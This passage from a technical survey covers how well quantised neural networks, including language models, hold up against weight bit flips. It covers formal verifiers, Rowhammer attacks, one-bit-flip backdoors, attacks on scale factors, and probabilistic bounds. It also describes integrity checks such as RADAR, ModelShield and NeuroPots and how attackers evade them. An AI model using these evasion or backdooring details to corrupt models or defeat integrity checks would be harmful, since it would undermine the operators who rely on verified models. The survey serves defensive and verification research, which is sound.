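SymPoly took about 30 seconds per task for the smallest digit network and about six minutes for the one with five layers of 50 neurons. For the networks with 100 neurons per layer, it took around 12 minutes with unchanged images and 34 minutes when pixels could vary. The MILP stage often finished in seconds, but in the hardest groups it averaged 13 minutes on the tasks it solved. Raising its time limit to four hours settled more tasks, mostly by proving that the property held. Without interval splitting, the number of undecided ACAS Xu tasks would have risen from 18 to 25.

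The figure of 5,120 hidden neurons applies only to the first experiment, which sampled the parameters. The largest networks that BFAVerifier examined in full had 500 hidden neurons and about 130,000 parameters.

### Attacks on more than one parameter

All these results assume that the attacker changes a single parameter. Zhang and colleagues justify this by stating that tools such as DeepHammer can typically cause only one flip, but in the published DeepHammer attack, Yao and colleagues physically flipped between 2 and 24 chosen bits in each model. Later attacks on real memory also produced far more flips, and none of the proofs would cover them.

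The assumption also fits poorly with how memory fails. BFAVerifier allows up to four flips in one 8-bit weight but none in the weight next to it. Rowhammer flips scattered cells, so two flips are much more likely to land in different weights than in the same one. Error correction makes the mismatch worse. A silent error on the GPU that *GPUThor* attacked needs at least three flips in a 16-byte chunk of memory, which holds sixteen 8-bit weights, so it would usually change more than one weight.

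A proof for one parameter is still valuable, because a single flip can do serious harm. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a method that planted backdoors in quantised image classifiers. The backdoors worked on 98.9% of triggered images on average, and average accuracy on clean images did not fall. Bit-flip tolerance with m = 1 would rule out such a backdoor for every triggered image within X.

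An attacker may also find it hard to flip the right bit. Abumandour and colleagues consider a memory module in which one bit in 100 million can flip. An attacker who maps a gigabyte of it has a 0.26% chance of finding a suitable cell for one specific bit. This suggests that a network with very few harmful bits is much harder to attack, although memory with more weak cells would give the attacker better odds, and a proof can't rely on the attacker being unlucky.

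BFAVerifier can help an operator find those bits. It lists every parameter that SymPoly fails to prove safe, and this list is certain to include every parameter whose corruption alone could break the specification on X. The operator could protect only these parameters, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be as few as 0.01% of the total. They acknowledge that an attacker could use the same list to choose targets.

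Protecting the parameters on BFAVerifier's list gives a stronger guarantee than protecting the bits that an attack search finds. When Yao and colleagues protected those bits on VGG-16, the search kept finding others. With BFAVerifier's list, no single unprotected parameter can cause the damage, although two of them together still might. The list also depends on the inputs X, so an operator would have to combine the lists for all the inputs that matter. Operators can't choose which parameters to protect by layer alone, because the listed parameters were more common in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks but in the middle layers of the small digit networks.

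Extending the proofs to two parameters is difficult because SymPoly would have to check every pair of parameters. The largest network that BFAVerifier examined in full has about 8.4 billion pairs. With unchanged images, SymPoly took roughly six milliseconds per parameter. At the same speed per pair, one image would take about a year and a half. SymPoly can already handle several intervals at once, but Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the pairs so that one analysis covers many of them without making the bounds too loose.

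### Biases, scale factors and rounding

Even one flip can fall outside the definition if it lands in a high-precision bias. BFAVerifier assumes that biases have the same bit width and step size as weights, which isn't true of the 32-bit biases that Abumandour and colleagues target. Their attack can use a flip in any bit of a network's high-precision values. In the same memory with few flippable cells, where the chance of flipping one exact bit was 0.26%, they estimate a 95% to 100% chance of flipping at least one of these bits, across six image classifiers.

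BFAVerifier could cover these biases with wider intervals without losing precision in the biases' own layer. But many of the resulting failures would probably be real, in which case the operator would have to protect the biases or store them with fewer bits.

The definition counts only weights and biases as targets, so it also omits the scale factor Δ, a stored number that every weight in a layer depends on. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025, describes Flip-S, an attack that flips bits in the scale factors of vision transformers to plant a backdoor. In the 4-bit example network, flipping one bit to reverse the sign of the output layer's scale factor, 1/7, turns the outputs from (0, −0.1429) into (0, 0.1429), which changes the class. The flip reverses the sign of every nonzero weight in the layer without changing any of the stored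 integers.

Protecting the scale factors should add little overhead, since there are few of them. Proving that the network tolerates bit flips in them would be harder, because one uncertain scale factor would affect a whole layer of weights.

The claim that BFAVerifier is complete assumes that the network's floating-point arithmetic is exact. The team enabled a setting that makes SymPoly's bounds allow for rounding errors, but the MILP stage has no such protection, because its constraints describe exact arithmetic and MILP solvers accept answers that satisfy the constraints to within a small tolerance.

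Allowing for rounding in one order of operations may not be enough either. Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026) give the example of adding 1, 1 and 2^53 in double precision. Adding the two 1s first gives 2^53 + 2, which is exact. Adding the 1s to 2^53 one at a time gives 2^53, because each is lost to rounding. A verifier using the first order would report a range containing only 2^53 + 2, and hardware using the second would produce a result outside that range. The slides describe two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that handle changes in the order of operations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with the same mismatch for certificates based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change with its input.

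For an honestly trained 8-bit network, rounding is probably a smaller concern than a second flipped weight. Rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when two classes have nearly equal scores, whereas one flipped sign bit changes a weight greatly. Ignoring rounding is riskier when the model comes from an untrusted source, because a dishonest supplier could use rounding to hide misbehaviour from the verifier, as Szász and colleagues did.

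### Larger models and later work

Zhang and colleagues chose quantised networks partly because floating-point ones are fragile. BFAVerifier could in principle use intervals wide enough to cover flipped exponent bits, but the team argues that almost any floating-point network has a harmful flip, so looking for attacks is more useful than attempting a proof.

For language models, the number of cases is a problem even with 8-bit weights. A model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10^10 single flips and about 2 × 10^21 pairs of flips. Checking every pair would take about 65,000 years at a billion pairs per second.

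With intervals, checking every single flip would take 8 billion analyses, one per parameter, if no interval needs splitting. At six milliseconds each, they would again take about a year and a half on one GPU, or less on many. But each analysis would have to cover a network about 60,000 times as large as the one timed at six milliseconds. The bounds also tend to loosen from layer to layer, and SymPoly has no rules for a language model's attention layers, which multiply changing signals by one another.

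BFAVerifier doesn't yet seem to have a successor that handles several parameters or much larger networks. The closest later work is theoretical. Wurm gives each parameter that a fault might affect its own interval, keeps the others exact, and allows any set of linear constraints on the parameters. A proof for such intervals would cover any number of simultaneous flips within them. It would also have to cover a vast number of combinations of values that no attacker could produce, so attempts to prove that a network tolerates a few flips would often fail even when it does.

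Linear constraints can't exclude those combinations, because if they allow a change to one weight and a separate change to another, they also allow half of each change at once. A verifier needs variables that can only be 0 or 1 to express a limit such as "at most one altered weight". The MILP stage uses such variables, and they are a large part of why it is slow.

Other researchers look for designs that withstand flips better. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compares network architectures, including some that replace arithmetic with logic gates and lookup tables. It warns that theories based on very small errors don't account for the large jumps that flips cause.

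A faster verifier would help only with networks that do tolerate the flips. Guo and colleagues broke 8-bit language models with one flip, so any specification that requires those models to answer the study's test questions correctly is false at m = 1, and no sound verifier can prove it. The operator of such a model would first have to change it or keep its most sensitive bits from flipping.

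## Bounds for small and random weight changes

Flipping a sign bit changes one weight by a large amount, whereas rounding and analogue drift change every weight slightly. Analogue drift occurs in accelerator chips that store each weight as a physical quantity, such as electrical conductance. The natural way to bound these small changes is to let every weight move simultaneously by up to ε in either direction.

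### The last layer

In the last layer, a class's score is a sum of activations z_j, the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. If every weight moves by at most ε, the score moves by at most

ε × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_n|).

The predicted class's score moves by the full amount when every weight shifts in the most harmful direction for its activation. A rival class's score can move just as far the other way. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as the margin, the gap between the two scores, is more than twice this amount. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound as a first step towards deeper networks.

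For example, suppose the activations are 1, 0.5, 0 and 2.5, which sum to 4, and the margin is 0.8. The prediction is safe for any ε below 0.8 / (2 × 4) = 0.1. If the layer's weights are 8-bit integers with a step size of 0.01, rounding moved each weight by at most 0.005, which is well within the limit, but flipping a sign bit moves a weight by 1.28, which is far above it.

The flip can be harmless even though it is outside the limit. It changes only one weight, so it moves the score by 1.28 times that weight's activation, which comes to 0, 0.64, 1.28 or 3.2 depending on the weight. A change of 0 or 0.64 is smaller than the margin and cannot alter the prediction. The bound does not cover these harmless flips because it applies one limit to all the weights, and a limit of 1.28 would allow every weight to move that far at once.

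### How the bounds grow through the layers

If each weight in an earlier layer changes by at most ε, each neuron in that layer is off by at most ε times the sum of the absolute activations it receives. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so a neuron in the next layer is off by at most that error times the sum of its own absolute weights. Tsai and colleagues multiply by the largest such sum in each layer in between, then by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights in the last layer. If the largest sum is 10 in every layer, each additional layer multiplies the bound by 10.

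These bounds are pessimistic because they assume that every error has the worst possible effect and that none cancel. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a tighter method. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, much as DeepPoly does, and follows the resulting linear expressions to the output. The layers before the changed one still produce exactly known values, so the approximation starts at the changed layer. The method searches for the largest ε at which the correct class is guaranteed to score highest.

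Weng and colleagues compared these certified limits with the changes made by a published attack. The attack altered the weights of a single layer to misclassify chosen images while keeping most other answers correct. The table gives their results for a ten-layer digit classifier:

| Layer changed | Largest ε proved safe | Largest change to a weight in the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |
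| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,800 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 170 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |

The true limit lies between the two columns. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable, because the values in both columns get smaller towards the earlier layers. But from layer 10 to layer 7, the weight change used by the attack falls by less than half, while the certified limit falls about 4,000-fold. Most of the fall in the certified limit probably comes from the approximation, which gets looser with every layer it passes through.

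Changes in several layers at once are harder to bound. If a weight w moves by a and the signal z that it multiplies has already moved by b, the product becomes

(w + a)(z + b) = wz + wb + az + ab.

The last term is a product of two unknowns. Weng and colleagues handle it by replacing each signal with a range of values, which is sound but loosens the bound further. Tsai and colleagues instead enlarge the weights in the formula to allow for the earlier changes, then add up each layer's separate error.

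Both methods also keep the input fixed. Their certificates therefore cover changes to the weights for one image, not for a whole set X.

### Rounding, drift and flipped bits

If the largest weight in each layer of the ten-layer digit classifier were 1, rounding the weights to 8 bits would move each one by up to about 0.004. That is within the certified limit for the last layer but 13 times the limit for layer 9. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight in the last layer would move it by 0.0079, just inside the limit, and flipping the next bit would exceed it. Flipping the sign bit would move the weight about 120 times as far as the limit allows. No useful ε could cover a flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight.

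Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, compared the errors caused by rounding and by bit flips in the weights of an 8-bit image classifier. For each, they measured the ratio of the weights' power (their mean square) to the errors' power. For rounding, the ratio was 33.6 decibels, so the weights had about 2,300 times the power of the errors. When 1% of the bits flipped at random, the ratio was −0.65 decibels, so the errors had more power than the weights.

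One advantage of the continuous bounds over proofs for flipped bits is that they cover any number of simultaneous changes, as long as each is small. If an operator protected the high bits of every weight, flips in the lowest k bits could move a weight by at most (2^k − 1) steps, and a single ε would cover every combination of those flips. With the limits in the table, this would work for only the lowest bit of each weight in the last layer and for no bits in the earlier layers.

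Weng and colleagues used their certified limits mainly to improve rounding. They required each rounded weight to stay within a set distance of the original, which raised the accuracy of an eight-layer network by about 10%. That distance was usually the median of the certified limits for 100 training images, so it was too large to guarantee anything for about half of those images. The limits served as a guide to which weights to round carefully, and the accuracy gain is an experimental result.

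Training can also make a network less sensitive to small weight changes. Tsai and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss, one for the worst-case error in their bound and one for large weights. They trained a four-layer digit classifier this way and attacked it by adjusting its weights within various limits. Its accuracy, averaged over those limits, was about twice that of a normally trained network. They acknowledge that the error term grows so quickly through the layers that the method suits only small changes.

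### When the weights are the unknowns

The methods above are sound, but they can fail to approve a safe network. In September 2026, Wurm showed that a complete method for continuous weight changes must solve a harder kind of problem than ordinary verification does.

When only the input varies, each neuron multiplies unknown signals by known weights and adds the results, so the calculation is linear. ReLU complicates this because the verifier has to work out which neurons are switched on, but for any given pattern the remaining equations are linear and easy to solve. When the weights vary as well, each neuron multiplies one unknown by another, and the next layer multiplies the result by more unknown weights, so the equations become higher-degree polynomials.

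For example, consider a network with no nonlinear activations, an input fixed at 1, and two weights, a and b, that can each take any value from 1.4 to 1.5. The network outputs a, b and their product ab, using b once for the second output and again for the third. Suppose the outputs are unsafe if the first two are equal and the third is 2. The only unsafe setting is then a = b = √2, which cannot be written exactly with finitely many digits.

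Wurm shows that a network can combine many such pieces to encode any system of polynomial equations. The problem of deciding whether such a system has a real solution is called the existential theory of the reals, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that a computer can quickly translate into it. This class contains all of NP, and researchers suspect that it is larger, partly because a solution may involve numbers like the square root of 2, or far more complicated ones, so there may be no short answer for a computer to check.

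Wurm proved that finding an unsafe setting of the weights is complete for this class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. This holds even for networks without nonlinear activations, although ordinary verification of those networks is easy because the whole network is one linear function. The result still holds when the range allowed for each weight shrinks as the network grows, so more precise hardware does not make the problem easier. Certifying that every setting is safe is correspondingly hard for ReLU networks.

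Bit flips in a quantised network can give each weight only finitely many values, so BFAVerifier's problem is in NP and has a mixed-integer linear encoding of reasonable size. Wurm shows that continuous weight changes have no such encoding unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

Replacing a list of flipped values with a continuous range makes approximate bounds easier to compute, but it can make the exact problem harder. The exact continuous problem matters mostly for analogue hardware, because digital memory cannot store irrational weights, such as the square root of 2, exactly.

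The theorem concerns the worst case, and its hard cases depend on whether some quantity can be exactly zero. A verifier that accepts a small safety margin would avoid those cases but might still be slow on others. Wurm also leaves open the cases where only one weight is uncertain and where the network uses each weight only once. The second does not apply to convolutional networks, which use each weight many times.

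Exact verification remains hard when the weight changes are random. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks is fast on average, even if random noise is added to every weight before verification. Guarantees against random faults therefore tend to be weaker and bound the probability of a failure.

### The probability that no critical bit flips

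Random faults have several causes. A high-energy particle can flip a bit as it passes through a chip, which is a particular concern in aircraft and spacecraft. Memory errors occur when the supply voltage is too low. A defective processor can produce wrong results from correct data.

The simplest model gives every bit the same probability p of flipping during some period, independently of the others. Call a bit critical if flipping it alone would break the specification. With n critical bits, the probability that none of them flips is

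(1 − p)^n.

If there are n = 1,000 critical bits and the probability p that each one flips is one in a million, the chance that none flips is 0.999999^1000, or about 99.9%. This changes little if the flips aren't independent, because the chance that at least one critical bit flips can never exceed n × p, which is 0.1% here. But if p is the probability per day, the chance that no critical bit flips in a year is about 69%.

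The calculation also leaves out flips that do harm only in combination. If the network has a million bits, the same p gives one expected flip and about a 26% chance of two or more. A proof that covers one flip at a time does not apply when two or more occur. If p were one in a billion, the chance of two or more flips would be about one in two million, and a proof for single flips would be almost enough by itself.

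If a verifier proves that the network tolerates any set of up to k bit flips, the probability that random flips break the specification is at most the probability that more than k occur.

### Probabilistic fault tolerance

In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues study guarantees that do not rely on a list of critical bits. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault-tolerant if faults raise its loss by ε or more with probability at most δ. Here ε refers to the increase in loss, not the size of a weight change. The probability is over both the random faults and the random choice of input.

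In their model, each neuron fails independently with a small probability p and then outputs zero. This suits neuromorphic hardware, in which every neuron is a physical component. A flipped bit can make a neuron's output much too large, so the results do not directly apply to flips in ordinary memory.

An exact calculation would have to consider every subset of n neurons that might fail, which takes 2^n runs of the network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that even approximating the average error to within a constant is NP-hard in general. They therefore restrict themselves to networks with wide layers, rare failures and neighbouring neurons that compute similar things. For these, they estimate the average error and its variance from derivatives:

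average ≈ p × Σ d_i, variance ≈ p × Σ d_i²,

where d_i estimates how much the output changes if neuron i fails. This takes about as long as running the network once. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result about how often a random quantity strays far from its average, then turns the two numbers into a guarantee.

For example, suppose the output is the average of 1,000 neurons that each produce 1, and each neuron fails independently with probability 0.001, dropping to 0. Failures lower the output by 0.001 on average, with a variance of about 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.000001. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the output falls by at least 0.01 is at most 0.000001 / 0.009², or about 1.2%. The actual chance is much smaller, about one in ten million, because at least ten neurons would have to fail when only one failure is expected. If the output came from a single neuron, it would drop to zero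 with probability 0.1%, and adding neurons that the network ignores would not help. A layer with very few neurons is vulnerable for the same reason.

An operator can strengthen a weak guarantee by running several copies of the network and taking the median of their outputs. If each copy misses the target less than a third of the time, the median misses it only when about half the copies do, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of copies. For a digit classifier, El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted at most a one in 100,000 chance that the loss would rise by 0.009 or more. Under their method, this required 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its first layer.

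These guarantees assume that the copies fail independently and that the network is smooth enough for derivatives to predict the effect of a failure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their approximation fails for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The guarantees therefore don't cover ReLU networks, although the formulas predicted the right size of error when the researchers tested them on one such network, VGG-16.

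### Training with random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues studied faults that an operator accepts in return for lower energy use. A chip's power use falls with the square of its supply voltage, but below a certain voltage some memory cells start to fail, and the number of errors grows exponentially as the voltage drops further. Error-correcting codes (ECC) are not enough at high error rates. If each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 64-bit word has two or more errors 13.5% of the time, and the usual code can correct only one.

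They combined three changes, the first of which was to the number format. Rounding each weight to the nearest step, instead of always rounding down, hardly affected a 4-bit network's normal accuracy. But when 0.5% of its bits flipped, its error rate was 7.7% with rounding to the nearest step and 90.4% with rounding down.

The second change, weight clipping, keeps every weight within a narrow range during training. This shrinks both the weights and the changes that flips make to them, so the relative damage is no smaller. Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping works because a network with small weights can produce a confident answer only by using many of them, so each one matters less. To test this, they trained a clipped network to give less confident answers. Its error rate with 1% of bits flipped rose from 13.1% to 29.4%, which supports the explanation.

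The third change is to flip random bits during training. At each step, the training program calculates the weight update twice, once for the intact weights and once for a copy with random flips, and applies the average. The flips differ every time, so the network cannot adapt to one pattern.

The table gives error rates for an 8-bit classifier of small colour photographs, averaged over 50 random flip patterns. The network has 5.5 million weights, so flipping each bit with probability 1% produces about 440,000 flips.

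| Training | No flips | 0.5% of bits | 1% of bits | 1.5% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved number format only | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| With clipping | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| With clipping and random flips | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| With clipping set per layer and random flips | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

The best combination saved about 20% of the memory's energy while adding less than 0.8 percentage points to the network's error rate. It also worked with error patterns recorded from two real chips. On one chip, the errors lined up in columns, which violates the assumption of independence, and they caused somewhat more harm at a similar rate of bit errors. Training on a single fixed pattern was much less useful. With 2.5% of bits flipped, a network trained that way had an error rate of 7.4% on its own pattern and 61.6% on others.

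All these results are averages over sampled patterns, so they describe how the network usually behaves but do not show that any particular input is safe. They also mostly concern flips in the weights. In a network trained on weight flips, flipping just 0.5% of the bits in the activations, which the same memory stores briefly, raised the error rate to about 20%.

### Silent data corruption

A defective chip can produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that such events could affect its model training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found the problem on about one machine in a thousand.

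Recent studies suggest that the model of independent single flips poorly describes these faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes an experiment that injected faults into a simulation of a GPU's logic gates, using over three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors it recorded. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number". A proof that allows one flipped bit per weight would not cover most of these errors.

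The faults also recur. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) deals with permanent defects that show up only under some operating conditions, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists temperature, workload and power fluctuations among the possible triggers. A chip with such a defect may keep making the same mistake while its neighbours make none. An older study of stored data at CERN, also described in the survey of storage failures, found 500 errors on 100 of 3,000 machines. If the errors had been spread at random, they would have affected about 460 machines.

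This clustering changes what a failure probability means to a user. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that their δ can describe many devices with permanent faults or many runs of one device with occasional faults. A failure rate of 0.1% could therefore mean that every device gives one bad answer in a thousand, or that one device in a thousand is always wrong. Repeating a calculation helps in the first case, but in the second it helps only if the copies run on different chips.

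Most of the recent work concerns training. *TrainSDC* reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined hardware that had failed in production, which researchers can rarely obtain.

For a proof about the stored model, corruption during training is less serious than a defect in the chip that runs the finished model. Training corruption ends up in the weights that the verifier later examines, so a sound verifier would take it into account, but a defective chip can produce wrong answers from correct weights.

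### When an attacker chooses the bits

In the example with 1,000 critical bits, the 99.9% guarantee holds because random faults rarely flip one of them. An attacker who can find and flip one breaks the specification every time. The guarantee does not cover this case because the probability p describes only spontaneous memory faults.

Stutz and colleagues compared the damage from targeted and random bit flips. They trained a network with random flips in 2% of its bits, or about 880,000 flips at each step. They then attacked it with a search that follows the gradient of the loss, and kept the most harmful result of 80 attempts with different settings. The table gives the resulting error rates, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

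| Training | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 480 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved number format only | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| With clipping | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| With clipping and random flips | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% |
| With clipping and chosen flips | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 55.1% | 77.4% |

Just 640 chosen bit flips ruined the network trained with random flips, fewer than a thousandth of the number it had trained with. A closely related network had an error rate of only 9.4% when a real chip's error pattern flipped 2.75% of its bits (about 1.2 million).

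Training with random flips still made the attack much harder. When the network was trained without clipping or flips, 160 chosen flips were enough to ruin it. Training with chosen flips also worked better here than it had for Rakin and colleagues, but for this network it was hardly better than training with random flips. None of these figures is a guaranteed minimum, because a better search might need fewer flips. Progressive bit search needed 2,253 flips on average to push the error rate of a network trained with random flips above 90%, so a defender who tested only with that search would have greatly overestimated the network's resistance.

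Redundancy has the same weakness. The median of 20 copies is reliable when the copies fail independently, but an attacker who knows which bits to flip can look for the same bits in each copy. The attacker needs to corrupt only about half the copies, or the component that computes the median.

If an attacker cannot choose which bits to flip, the flips are closer to the random model but can be far more common. The flips that *GPUThor* reports for the RTX A6000 amount to about 13 per million bits. If hammering flipped a model's bits at random at that rate, the chance of hitting at least one of 1,000 critical bits would be about 1.3% instead of 0.1%. A network with a million bits would also have about 13 flips at once, more than a proof for single flips covers. The attacker could then try again in another part of memory.

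## Keeping the running weights equal to the verified ones

An operator whose network does not tolerate bit flips can still rely on a proof by keeping the running weights equal to the verified ones. This works however many bits an attacker can flip, even for the 8-bit language models that a single flip can ruin, but it requires several assumptions about the system that runs the network.

### The argument and its premises

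The argument has four premises:

1. A sound verifier proved that f_θ(x) meets the specification for every input x in X.
2. The user's input belongs to X.
3. The program and the hardware compute f correctly from the weights they read, apart from rounding errors that the proof allows for.
4. Every weight that enters the computation has its verified value.

The output is then f_θ(x), which the proof covers, so it meets the specification.

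An integrity check supports only the premise about the weights, and only under these conditions:

- The check covers every stored number that affects the output, including biases and scale factors.
- The reference value comes from the verified file, and the attacker cannot change it.
- No fault hits the checker itself.
- The copy that the checker reads is the copy that the arithmetic uses, and it does not change in between.
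- If the check fails, the operator withholds the output and restores the verified weights.

The premise that the computation is correct needs separate support, because bit flips in the code or in a language model's cached results can change the output without changing any weight.

Loading software may rearrange or convert the weights on their way to the GPU, so the bytes in GPU memory can differ from the verified file even when nothing is wrong. When they differ, the operator has to compute the reference value for checking the running weights from a trusted conversion of the file. A reference computed from GPU memory at start-up would include any flip that had already happened.

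### How many changes a checksum misses

To detect a change, a checker computes a short value, or tag, from the weights and compares it with the reference. If the tag has n bits and depends on a secret key, then ideally an attacker can only guess, and a change goes undetected with probability 2^−n. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts per second for a year would get past a 32-bit tag about seven times on average, but would have about a 1 in 600 million chance of getting past a 64-bit tag even once.

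*RADAR* uses much shorter tags, which fit in a processor's on-chip memory, where Rowhammer cannot reach them. It divides each layer into groups of weights and computes two bits per group. A secret key decides whether each weight is added to a sum M or subtracted from it. The two bits are

⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, suppose a group contains 10, −3, 7 and 20, and the key subtracts only the −3. Then M = 10 + 3 + 7 + 20 = 40, and both bits are 0. Flipping the sign bit of 7 turns it into −121, which lowers M to −88 and changes both bits to 1. But if a flip turns 20 into 21, M becomes 41 and neither bit changes.

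A single sign-bit flip changes M by 128, which always changes the tag. A flip in the next bit changes M by 64 and goes undetected about half the time, and a flip in the lowest bit nearly always goes undetected. The design tolerates these misses because progressive bit search mostly picks sign bits. They made up 913 of the 1,000 flips it chose in ResNet-18 and all 1,000 in ResNet-20.

The check runs on each chunk of weights as it arrives from DRAM. In tests on ResNet-18, it detected about 96% of the bit flips chosen by an attacker. With 512 weights per group, it added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated processor. A standard error-detecting code, a 13-bit cyclic redundancy check, added 9.7% and needed more than six times as much storage.

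An attacker who knows the scheme can try to flip pairs of sign bits whose effects on M cancel. The key hides which pairs cancel, and each group contains weights that are far apart in memory, at a spacing that is also secret. When *RADAR* simulated this attack on ResNet-20 with 20 flips, detection was about as good as before. The attacker can also flip the second-highest bits instead of the sign bits, but ruining ResNet-20 this way took about 30 flips instead of ten. *RADAR* adds a third bit per group to detect these flips.

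When RADAR finds an altered group, it sets all the group's weights to zero. Ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and this repair raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. That may be enough to keep a service running, but the proof no longer applies because up to 5,120 weights now differ from the verified ones. To keep the proof, the operator would have to stop and reload the model, which *RADAR* mentions as a slower option.

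### Hashing every weight after use

*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) hashes all the weights after the network has computed its answer but before the server sends it. A Rowhammer flip that affected the answer is normally still in memory at that point, so the hash no longer matches, and the server can reload the correct weights. A check before the computation would miss any flip that occurred during it.

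The cost depends heavily on the hash. The team measured these times on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card:

| Network | Inference | Check with SHA-256 | Check with xxHash | xxHash with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.1 ms | 28.7 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.5 ms | 74.3 ms | 12.5 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.0 ms | 164.2 ms | 22.1 ms | 0.37 ms |

SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic hash, while xxHash is a faster function that its designer did not build to resist attackers. Either one processes a layer block by block, which makes poor use of a GPU. The tree splits the layer's n blocks into c chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel, and then hashes the results. If each extra block takes time t, the total is

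(n/c − 1) × t + (c − 1) × t,

which is smallest when c = √n. A layer of 10,000 blocks then takes 198 steps instead of 9,999. With the tree, the check added less than 2% to the inference time of all three networks.

The hashes use no key and are stored in ordinary memory beside the weights. Guo and colleagues argue that this is safe against Rowhammer because forging a matching hash would take many flips in both directions, and they assume all the cells in one memory row flip in the same direction. They also argue that an attacker cannot flip a weight back before the check, because each cell flips only one way.

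This argument fails if the attacker can write freely to memory, as GPUBreach did by corrupting a page table. Such an attacker can change the weights and store a matching hash. xxHash is another weak point. If an attacker can flip more than 64 cells in a layer, there are more combinations of flips than 64-bit hash values, so some combinations probably leave the hash unchanged. Finding one may be difficult, but xxHash does not guarantee this. A secret key would prevent the attacker from searching for such combinations in advance, but the design omits one because keeping it on the chip would require new hardware.

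### Cost and timing for a language model

A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, which a GPU that reads memory at 1 TB per second can read in 16 ms. Generating one token requires about the same amount of reading. A separate check of the weights before every token would therefore roughly double the time per token, even if the hashing took no time. The check adds proportionally less time when the model processes a long prompt or many requests at once, because the GPU then does more arithmetic with each weight it reads.

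Checking once every 1,000 tokens adds only 0.1% to generation time, but by the time a check finds a flip, the server may have sent up to 1,000 tokens from an altered model. The server could instead hold back each answer until a final check passes. For a 500-token answer that takes about 8 seconds to generate, this would add 16 ms. However, users could no longer read the answer as the model writes it, and any cached results from earlier requests would also have to come from runs that passed the check.

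A check misses any flip that happens between it and the next use of the weights. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* proposes a hash check for cached results that has the same gap. Checking after use catches lasting flips, but it misses faults on the read path, such as those from Dumont and colleagues' laser or Deep-Dup, because they leave the stored weights intact.

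A checker that computes the tag from the fetched copy could catch these faults, and it would avoid the second read because it would use the same data as the arithmetic. But the tag is complete only when the last weight in a group has arrived, so the system must either wait before using the group or be ready to discard the result. The check also cannot detect a fault in the arithmetic that follows.

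### Protecting only some of the weights

Some defences save time by covering only part of the model, but choosing that part in advance is difficult. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) ran an attack search on ResNet-20 three times with different images, and no layer received a flip in all three runs. It therefore adds decoys to attract the flips.

Attack searches tend to select weights with large gradients, and a weight's gradient is the signal it receives multiplied by an error term. NeuroPots alters the network so that a few "honey neurons" send unusually strong signals, which enlarges the gradients of the weights that receive them. It computes checksums only for these decoy weights, about 0.5% of the weights in ResNet-34, and restores altered ones from a protected backup. This adds 0.69 ms to ResNet-34's 14 ms running time and 99 KB to its 22 MB of storage.

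An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this bypasses the defence completely. The decoys might also fail to attract attacks that do not use gradients. A more basic problem for the argument about proofs is that the checker never examines the other 99.5% of the weights. The decoys also change the network, so the operator would have to verify the altered version.

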